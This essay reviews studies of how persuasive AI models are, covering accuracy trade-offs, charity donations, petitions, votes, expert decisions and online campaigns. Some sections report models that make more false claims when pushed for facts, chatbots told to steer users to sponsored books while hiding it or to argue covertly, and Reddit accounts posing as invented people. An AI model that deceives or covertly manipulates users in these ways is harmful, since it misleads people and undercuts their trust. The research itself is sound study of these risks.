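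The average accuracy score for claims was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to give plenty of information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The same instruction cut GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o lowered its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and reward modelling lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of methods, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

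A lower share of accurate claims does not mean that people heard fewer of them. At roughly 25 claims per conversation with the instruction to give information and 10 without it, people who talked with the March 2025 GPT-4o heard

25 × 0.62 = 15.5 accurate and 9.5 inaccurate claims with the instruction, and

10 × 0.78 = 7.8 accurate and 2.2 inaccurate claims without it.

The instruction roughly doubled the accurate claims and more than quadrupled the inaccurate ones.

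The inaccurate claims could have made the models more persuasive, or they could have been a by-product of trying to say more. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. Telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. A comparison across all the study's conditions provides better evidence. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

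More persuasive models are not always less accurate. When the researchers gave models the same training in conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy seems to arise when a method pushes a model to make more factual claims than it can get right.

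### Whether people notice

If listeners could spot false claims, the truth would have an advantage whatever the persuader did. In the 2026 contest between models, debaters and other people, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people being persuaded afterwards whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means the two measures had only 0.25% of their variation in common.

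The feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasiveness across the contest's 13 conditions, compared with 89% for all claims. With only 13 conditions, the gap between those figures is weaker evidence than persuadees' failure to notice falsehoods, but it fits the view that a claim can persuade whether or not it is true.

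This doesn't prove that people are gullible, since the person being persuaded might have had to judge dozens of claims in fifteen minutes, on a subject someone else chose. Many people would do better with time to look things up. But the conspiracy experiments suggest that education alone offers little protection, since more educated participants were only slightly harder to persuade. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the model was honest or dishonest.

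### Persuasion as a test of knowledge

A persuasive conversation shows that a model can find material that a particular listener will accept. Even a good lie takes some knowledge, because it has to fit what the listener already believes, and misleading someone with true facts takes more. But when listeners can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, the change in their opinions is a poor measure of how well the model knows its subject.

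A short instruction to be accurate reduced GPT-4o's false claims about conspiracy theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model must have been able to identify many of them as false. In the British political conversations, most of the models had no instruction to lie, but they still became less accurate when they had to supply more facts. This suggests that they were adding facts they couldn't recall reliably. Such errors may still persuade people who don't check them.

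The 2024 conversations are much better evidence of command of the facts. GPT-4 Turbo had to answer whatever theory a stranger brought up, nearly all the claims the fact-checker examined were true, and people's beliefs moved towards the truth. No human persuaders took part, so the experiments can't show that a person would have done worse. Costello and colleagues think people might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people could do that for whatever theory a stranger might name.

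In the 2026 contest, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The models' average lead of about 5 points over elite debaters includes both groups. That lead is a reasonable sign that the more accurate models used knowledge better than the debaters did in a text chat, but it is mainly a sign that the less accurate ones were convincing.

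## Whether the effects last and lead to action

Most of the comparisons between models and people described so far measured opinions straight after the conversation. Someone who moves 13 points towards a policy after a chat may drift back within weeks, or may keep the new opinion and never act on it. Experiments that measure actions are rarer, and only one of those below compared a model with human persuaders. The others compared a model with a neutral chat, a search page or a model arguing the opposite, so they can show that a model affects what people do, but not that it does so better than a person would.

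### Raising money for charity

Study 4, the last in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest, tested fundraising. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and paid them on the same terms as in the opinion study. Participants had a text conversation, typically for ten minutes, with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier studies. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. All participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, keeping the rest.

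People who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group (interval 16.6 to 26.0), and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The Claude group therefore gave 14.7 pence more than the canvasser group (11.3 to 18.1). The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective (21.3 ÷ 6.6 = 3.2), but the difference is more reliable than the ratio because the canvassers' effect is small and uncertain. If that effect were 11.6 pence, the top of its interval, the ratio would be below two.

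The average can rise because more people give or because each donor gives more, and both happened here. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers (2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher (10.0 to 15.8). Larger gifts explain most of the lead. Nobody could give more than £1, so six extra donors in every hundred could have raised the average by at most

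0.06 × 100 = 6 pence.

On these estimates, at least 8.7 of the 14.7 pence came from larger gifts.

The stakes were small, however. Participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received, and the most generous choice cost them £1. While working for Save the Children, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Someone who gives 80 pence after a conversation may still refuse to set up a monthly payment, and a canvasser's skill may lie in getting people to agree to one.

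The small sum doesn't make the comparison unfair, because both sides asked for the same amount. The money was also real, so even people who agreed just to be polite had to pay. But the result doesn't show whether Claude would still lead if people had to give an amount they would miss. Hackenburg and colleagues say that persuasiveness may differ for large or recurring donations.

The researchers also helped Claude by telling it to explain what individual donations achieve in practice, an approach that had worked well in earlier research. The canvassers had to type every message from scratch, as in the opinion studies.

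Participants rated Claude above the professional canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation might have moved them to give. One of the largest gaps was on whether they had a concrete plan for giving. They also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their conversation partner more highly.

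### Signing petitions

Claude used the approach from the study of political action that Hackenburg and colleagues released in April 2026. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the researchers used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 to try to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations averaged seven minutes. No human persuaders took part, and the control group had a neutral chat with an AI.

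The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Signers also had to agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it.

Other actions changed less. In the first experiment, people gave 8 pence more of a bonus to the organisation. They also clicked 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that raised money for it. The effect on clicks is no longer clear when the petition on child poverty is left out.

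The researchers reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing, some of which used face-to-face canvassing, and found that the models had similar or larger effects. This is only weak evidence that models are more persuasive than people, because the experiments varied widely.

More surprisingly, the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not generally the ones that produced the most signatures. The two effects should have risen together if people signed because they had changed their minds. The first experiment combined five models with three types of conversation, and across these 15 versions the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which could easily be chance.

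In earlier research, telling a model to give information about the issue had worked best for changing opinions. For getting signatures, it worked worst of the eight strategies, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. In the first experiment, the versions that people felt they had learned most from also tended to increase support most (a correlation of 0.87), but they produced no more signatures than the others (−0.15).

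The likely reason is that the models affected different people in different ways. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A longtime opponent of nuclear weapons already agrees with the petition but may never have been asked to sign one. Political scientists distinguish this mobilisation of existing supporters from persuasion in the narrow sense.

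People may still sometimes act because they have changed their minds, despite the low correlations. The correlations were calculated across only 8 or 15 versions of a conversation, rather than across individuals. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

The result still makes it hard to predict actions from the opinion contests. Models seem to beat debaters on a 0 to 100 scale largely by supplying more facts, but extra facts did not lead to more signatures. This makes Study 4 more valuable, because it directly tested whether models also beat people at prompting an action and found that they did. We can't tell from the petition experiments whether a canvasser would have collected more signatures than the models did.

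### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines another kind of action, shopping. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored" and did not tell most participants. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

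| How people looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, but told to hide its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

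The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had no clear effect. The chat format added little. People chose sponsored books much more often when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and the warning and labels reduced this increase by an amount that could be due to chance.

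Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, because people steered by the chatbot valued their choice about as much as everyone else. The result could also mean that the chatbot changed which book people picked without making them want it more. Most people in every group preferred the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

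No human bookseller took part in the study, which compared the chatbot with a search page. A good bookseller can ask readers what they last enjoyed and explain why they might like a particular novel, but a search page can't do either. The gap between 61.2% and 22.4% is therefore the chatbot's lead over a search page, and we can't infer from it how the chatbot would compare with a bookseller.

### Saying how one would vote

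*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) describes experiments in which models argued for one of two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. This study also had no human persuaders.

More than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. They put this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but clearly larger than he would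 expect from campaign advertisements.

A shift of 3.9 points in preference might not change any votes. On a scale where 100 means complete preference for Trump, someone who moves from 90 to 86 would still vote for him. So Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. For each candidate, the table compares people who had talked to a model supporting that candidate with people who had talked to a model supporting the rival.

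| Election | Candidate | Gain in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These figures compare people who talked to opposing persuaders, so they are larger than the effect of one conversation. Compared with their own earlier answers, Americans who talked to the pro-Harris model became 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her. Those who talked to the pro-Trump model became 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him.

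People may also not vote the way they say they will. They may hear from the other side for weeks before the election, and then they have to turn up. Not everyone follows through on their intentions, as the COVID-19 vaccination survey in the first section showed.

The models had little room to raise turnout, because more than half of the Americans already rated their chance of voting at 100%. Talking to a model that backed their own candidate raised the average rating by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters. In Canada there was no clear overall effect. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so voters who meet such a model without warning may react differently.

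### Experts who follow their assistant

People may also change a decision at work because of a model's advice, even when no debate has been announced. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this. The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes how 50 specialists in causal analysis (using data to work out what causes what) did a realistic task with an AI coding agent.

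According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and the task took about an hour. Participants estimated the benefits of an advisory programme for the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it.

Before the final recommendation, participants faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. Without their knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the recommendation. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

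On the four choices of method, participants took the agent's option 86% of the time. Because of the coin flip, the figure would have been about 50% without the agent's influence. Even when participants had already taken a side, the agent's preference made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch.

The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. The agent's preference about the recommendation shifted it by 17 percentage points, which could be chance in such a small group (P = 0.069). But the choices of method influence the recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's preferences alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so its result is more tentative than the 86%.

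When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

An 86% success rate is hard to compare with a shift of a few points in opinion. The researchers deliberately chose close decisions that a little influence could change, and accepting a competent assistant's suggestion takes less effort than overruling it. They can't tell whether participants were convinced or just went along. No participants worked with a human colleague instead of the agent, and a respected colleague might have had just as much influence. According to KIberblick, the researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

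### What is left after months

A change in opinion can fade, but a donation or signature remains once a person has given it. If the action comes later, as a vote does, the effect depends on how much of the change in opinion is left by then.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contest. In the three opinion studies, 2,782 of them rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table gives the effects of these conversations in percentage points.

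| | Straight after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| Models' lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

The models still had a larger effect than the human persuaders, but the gap had shrunk by almost three quarters. The human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

It is tempting to conclude that models change minds more durably than people do, since the models kept 14% of their effect and the human persuaders only 5%. The data don't require this. Suppose that both had kept 14%. The human effect would then be

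7.3 × 0.14 = 1.0 point,

and the models' lead would be

5.6 × 0.14 = 0.8 points.

Both figures lie within the intervals in the table. The models may therefore be ahead months later simply because they started further ahead.

About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the fundraising study got a new £1 bonus. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so most of Claude's original lead of 14.7 pence had disappeared. That loss would matter a great deal to a charity hoping to win regular supporters, but not to one that collects the money at the end of the chat.

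The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. But in the opinion studies, people answered the follow-up at similar rates whether they had talked to a model or a person, which makes the comparison between the two more trustworthy.

Studies with shorter follow-ups have found that more of the effect remained. In the US voter experiment, about a third of it remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. Lin and colleagues still found a lasting change when they assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original view. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments, belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months.

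Changes in opinion may fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If two thirds of an effect disappeared every month, a shift of 12.9 points would fall below 0.2 points after four months. Yet the models in the British contest still had an effect of 1.9 points after a typical gap of ten months. But the experiments differ in subject, country and model, so combining them gives only a rough idea of the pattern.

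### Talking to a model again and again

These follow-ups mostly measure how much of the effect of a single conversation on a subject remains, but people who use chatbots may return to the same subject many times. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effects.

Repeated conversations could change opinions much more if their effects add up. If each conversation leaves a lasting 1.9 points and these add up, ten conversations would leave 19 points, and a 1.5-point lead over human persuaders would become 15 points. If each conversation only restores the opinion that the previous one produced, ten conversations would leave the same 1.9 points ten months after the last one. The person would still hold the stronger opinion for as long as the conversations continued, which could be long enough to reach an election.

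Adding together the effects of several conversations probably overstates how much models persuade. Someone who has already moved towards a position has less room to move further, and a second conversation may repeat the same arguments. People may also grow warier. In the quiz with cash prizes for persuading, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false answers became less persuasive as the quiz went on.

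People in that quiz had a partner who might be misleading them, whereas users usually return to a chatbot because it has been helpful. The analysts in Anthropic's trial, who had an honest and competent assistant, rarely went against it. Repeated use could therefore make a model more persuasive once people have learned to rely on it, even if it makes a model less persuasive when people catch it lying.

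## Whether laboratory results hold in campaigns and online

In nearly all of the experiments described above, people agreed to take part, usually for pay, before anyone tried to persuade them. A campaign has to get people's attention first, and most people ignore political messages. A model that persuades better than any person in the laboratory could therefore still change few minds outside it.

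Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the leading models out-argue experts in studies, but sees almost no trace of their influence in elections or on social media. Because persuasion is hard to grade as right or wrong, he also treats it as a test of whether AI's progress on easily graded tasks carries over to vaguer ones.

Linch places models between the median person and the median professional, partly because he defines persuasion broadly enough to include grabbing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. A model that argues well with a willing listener has shown only one of the skills this definition covers. He gives more weight to his overall impression of what models have achieved in the world than to experiments, which he considers contrived. He is moderately uncertain about this view, and adds that experiments may not show the models'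 best performance.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes the ability to persuade from influence. He calls persuasiveness the easy part. He considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change an opinion they already hold.

Some of the researchers behind the laboratory results largely agree that it is hard to get people's attention outside a study. David Rand, who worked on the conspiracy and election experiments, says it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot, according to AIhub. Hackenburg and colleagues say the long text conversations in their contest would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

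### What the laboratory supplies free

Persuaders in the British contest had several advantages that a campaign has to work for. The researchers paid persuadees about £12 an hour for their attention. Conversations were long enough for a model to make dozens of claims. The persuadees had also volunteered, and Tadepalli thinks that such volunteers probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. He adds that people in a study treat the model as a trusted source by default.

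His point about weak beliefs is the most doubtful. Among people who opposed a policy at the start of the contest, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. GPT-4 Turbo also weakened conspiracy theories that people believed firmly. But all of these people were willing to discuss the subject.

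Campaign texts reach voters in a much less favorable setting than a laboratory. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter, told NPR in July 2026 that she sometimes gets five political messages a day (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). She said that even if an AI claimed to be giving her good information, she would have no idea who was behind it.

### How many people answer

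Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people for political conversations with a chatbot by advertising on Meta's social networks. Their first advertisement, which offered participants no payment, cost about $200 and led to 55 conversations. The second offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two.

This small exercise became well known when the journal *Science* included it in a feature on AI persuasion in August 2026. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of the feature, says that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. That count slightly understates their willingness, since another 29 people began a conversation but stopped after one message. The researchers didn't offer anyone a dollar to talk to a human instead, so we don't know how many would have accepted.

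Campaigns that text voters get similar results. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that give a model approved material and have it hold thousands of conversations a day, sometimes to change voters' minds and sometimes just to learn what they care about. According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot.

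In April 2026, two organisations used a chatbot to support Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. They texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and got more than 10,000 replies, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Subtext, which sells AI texting to campaigns, advertises a 2% response rate from nearly 71,000 texts and calls it well above the industry's usual level. Those texts brought in 115 donations, about one for every 600 sent.

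Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another seller, gave NPR a higher figure of 5% to 10%. But he also said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both statements can be true if each voter received several texts.

| Approach | Number approached | Responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 wrote at least two messages | 0.9% |
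| Wisconsin court election, April 2026 | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replied | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% of texts |
| Midterm campaign cited by Tadepalli, 2026 | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
| Campaign advertised by Subtext | Nearly 71,000 texts | Not given | 2% |

A rough calculation shows how much these rates matter. In the British contest, models moved opinions by 12.9 points among the people whom the researchers later surveyed again. Suppose that a campaign's chatbot has the same effect on the 1.7% of voters who reply, and none on the rest. The average effect across everyone the campaign targeted is

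0.017 × 12.9 = 0.22 points.

Months later, only 1.9 points of the models' effect remained, which gives

0.017 × 1.9 = 0.03 points.

Even these figures may be too high, because they are based on the assumption that everyone who replies stays for a full conversation. Some people reply only to complain. In the campaign Tadepalli cites, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

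The same arithmetic applies to human persuaders. They moved opinions by 7.3 points in the same data, so if 1.7% of voters replied to them, their average effect would be 0.12 points. To match the model's 0.22, they would need replies from

1.7% × (12.9 ÷ 7.3) = 3.0% of voters.

A friend or familiar local volunteer might well manage that, but a paid stranger sending texts might not. None of these campaigns reported how often voters reply to texts from paid strangers.

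The reply rates are also a poor measure of the models' own appeal. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when the voter answers. A rate of 1.7% therefore mostly reflects how people feel about political texts. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks campaigns have made texting less effective by overusing it and that AI won't fix this. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that texts without AI have a small effect on turnout.

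A small average effect can still add up over a large population. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the $1 advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 extra votes. They assumed each conversation would work as well as in their survey experiments, where an effect of about 5 percentage points remained after five weeks. They suspect the total is too high, because a university ran the advertisement and people respond more readily to universities than to other senders. In the transcripts, people recruited through Meta also seemed less willing to engage than paid survey-takers.

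### What elections and influence operations can show

Tadepalli also looks for effects of AI in the 2026 midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. He reasons that if the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

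This is weak evidence about chatbots. A video made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections or supply dozens of facts on request, as a chatbot can. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, such as who answers the phone and who turns out to vote, so Republicans might have lost by even more without the advertisements. If the rough calculation above is right, a texting campaign would move average opinion by about a fifth of a point, which is too little to detect within a four-point polling error. The election results are evidence against an enormous effect, but they are compatible with the effect of chatbots that the laboratory results and reply rates imply.

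Taylor, the candidate the Wisconsin chatbot supported, won easily. Her margin is no better evidence for chatbots than the Republican defeat is against them, because only about 1% of the more than one million voters who got the texts replied.

Tadepalli's other example is foreign influence operations, in which governments or their allies secretly try to sway opinion abroad. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on ChatGPT's use in operations from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. Its first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many operators had ChatGPT write replies.

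The failures support Simon's view that getting people's attention is the hard part. But the first report dates from 2024, before most of the models that beat the debaters existed. The operators were also using AI to fill social media with posts and comments, which is unlike a long conversation with one person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations have since begun using AI to hold two-way conversations.

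OpenAI's reports are also a biased sample, because the company can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy operations are easier to catch than skilful ones. People whose minds a hidden campaign has changed may never know it. A list of known failures therefore can't establish how often such operations succeed. This doesn't make a successful hidden campaign likely, and a large one would probably leave some trace.

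Some political scientists expect the effects to stay small even as the technology spreads. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan, Yamil Velez and two colleagues predict that most people will still consume little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

### Persuasion inside an everyday chatbot

People who delete campaign texts may still use a chatbot every day. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics, so a company that secretly instructed its chatbot to favor one side would already have an audience. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and many people noticed.

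*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach. The researchers built their own chatbot service, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. In August 2026, after participants had used the service for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups.

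For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when it could bring the subject up naturally, and at most once per conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of the people who had used the unmodified chatbot also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in an ordinary survey experiment.

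| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

Velez and colleagues expected nearly every user in the covert group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They paid users to have at least ten conversations a week, or eighty in all, but users averaged only 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income when the chatbot argued for it, and 1.8 when it argued against it.

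Missed opportunities explain only part of the weak result. If the 60% of users who encountered the subject had each responded as people did to an open conversation, the average effect would have been

0.60 × 0.36 = 0.22 standard deviations.

The actual effect was less than a sixth of that. A passing remark seems far less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject, which fits the earlier evidence that models persuade by supplying a lot of information.

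Timing may also explain some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. In the British contest, 14% of the models' effect remained after several months. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 to 0.05, close to the covert result.

An earlier test on the same users suggests that the researchers' covert instructions could change opinions when the subject came up. The researchers paid these users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told to present social media favourably to some and even-handedly to others. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

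This is the best field evidence for the sceptics, because the researchers assigned people at random and counted everyone in the covert group, including those who never saw an argument. They also made the test easy for the chatbot. They chose basic income because few Americans have fixed views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money. A chatbot would have fewer openings to discuss abortion or immigration.

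Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. Their conclusion doesn't cover people who ask a chatbot directly about a policy or a candidate. These people choose the subject and are already paying attention, so their conversations are much more like the laboratory ones. The experiment also had no human persuaders, and a person dropping hints about basic income for eight weeks might have been no more persuasive.

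### Covert arguments on ChangeMyView

The most striking field evidence for the models comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts there to post arguments written by models, including GPT-4o. According to Linch, the accounts were at the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds.

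The researchers did this without asking the people they were trying to persuade. Some of the accounts also posed as people with invented personal histories, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the experiment after it became public in 2025 and caused widespread anger.

Linch thinks the deception makes the result more realistic, because anyone using AI to manipulate people would also lie. That is a fair point about the danger, but the deception also makes the comparison with people harder to interpret, since a human user who invented the ideal life story for every discussion might also have changed more minds.

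The experiment had no human control group working under the same conditions. Ordinary users choose which posts to answer, write in their spare time and may not care much whether they win. A model that answers at length every time has an advantage over them that it would not have over paid, motivated people. The percentile also leaves the size of the effect unclear. If most users rarely change anyone's mind, an account could reach the 98th percentile while failing most of the time.

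People who post on ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so they are willing listeners, as laboratory participants are. But they weren't paid or told that they were in an experiment. The Zurich result therefore suggests that the models' persuasiveness doesn't depend on paying people or on their knowing that they are being studied. It can't show whether a model could hold the attention of someone who never asked for an argument.

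OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on the same kind of argument without posting anything. The model wrote replies similar to those on the forum, and contractors rated how persuasive they were. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human replies. On a bell curve, that is about 0.8 standard deviations above the average, while the live accounts' 98th percentile is about 2.1. Linch infers that the live accounts did more than a standard deviation better, and he takes this as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do.

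That inference is weak because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI asked outsiders which arguments seemed persuasive, and Chen and colleagues criticise its method because such ratings rarely match real changes of opinion. The Zurich researchers counted changes of mind among the people who had posted the opinions. They could also use false identities for their accounts. Any of these differences could have produced the gap, even if GPT-4o's ability was the same in both tests.

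### An experiment that could decide the matter

Neither the randomized study by Velez and colleagues, which had no human persuaders, nor the Zurich researchers' study of real users fairly compared models with people. A decisive experiment would randomly divide a list of voters into three groups: one texted by trained people, one texted by a model, and one texted by neither. It would compare the whole groups, including people who ignored the messages, so that the results reflected both getting attention and arguing well.

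Such an experiment would have to be very large. By a common rule of thumb, a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people in each group. With a standard deviation of 26 points, detecting an average effect of 0.22 points would take

16 × (26 ÷ 0.22)² = about 220,000 people per group.

If people and models both got a reply rate of 1.7%, the model's lead would be only about 0.1 points, and detecting it would take more than a million people per group. Asking them all about their opinions would be very expensive. Turnout would be cheaper to measure because American public records list who voted, though not for whom.

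Researchers could run two experiments. In the first, they could randomly assign a person or a model to open and continue the exchange, and count how many voters reply and keep talking. In the second, they could send everyone the same opening text and randomly assign only those who reply to a person, a model or a neutral chat. Detecting a lead of 5.6 points, as in the British contest, would then take only about 350 people in each group. At a reply rate of 1.7%, researchers would have to text roughly 60,000 voters to find enough people, far fewer than the Wisconsin campaign reached.

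## The case that models know more than they can use

In a persuasion experiment, the researchers choose the subject and the model only has to shift an opinion. Practical problems are rarely so well defined. Someone with a sudden headache, or with a shop that keeps running out of stock, has to work out what is wrong, choose what to do and then do it. Some critics think language models fail to use most of what they know on problems like these.

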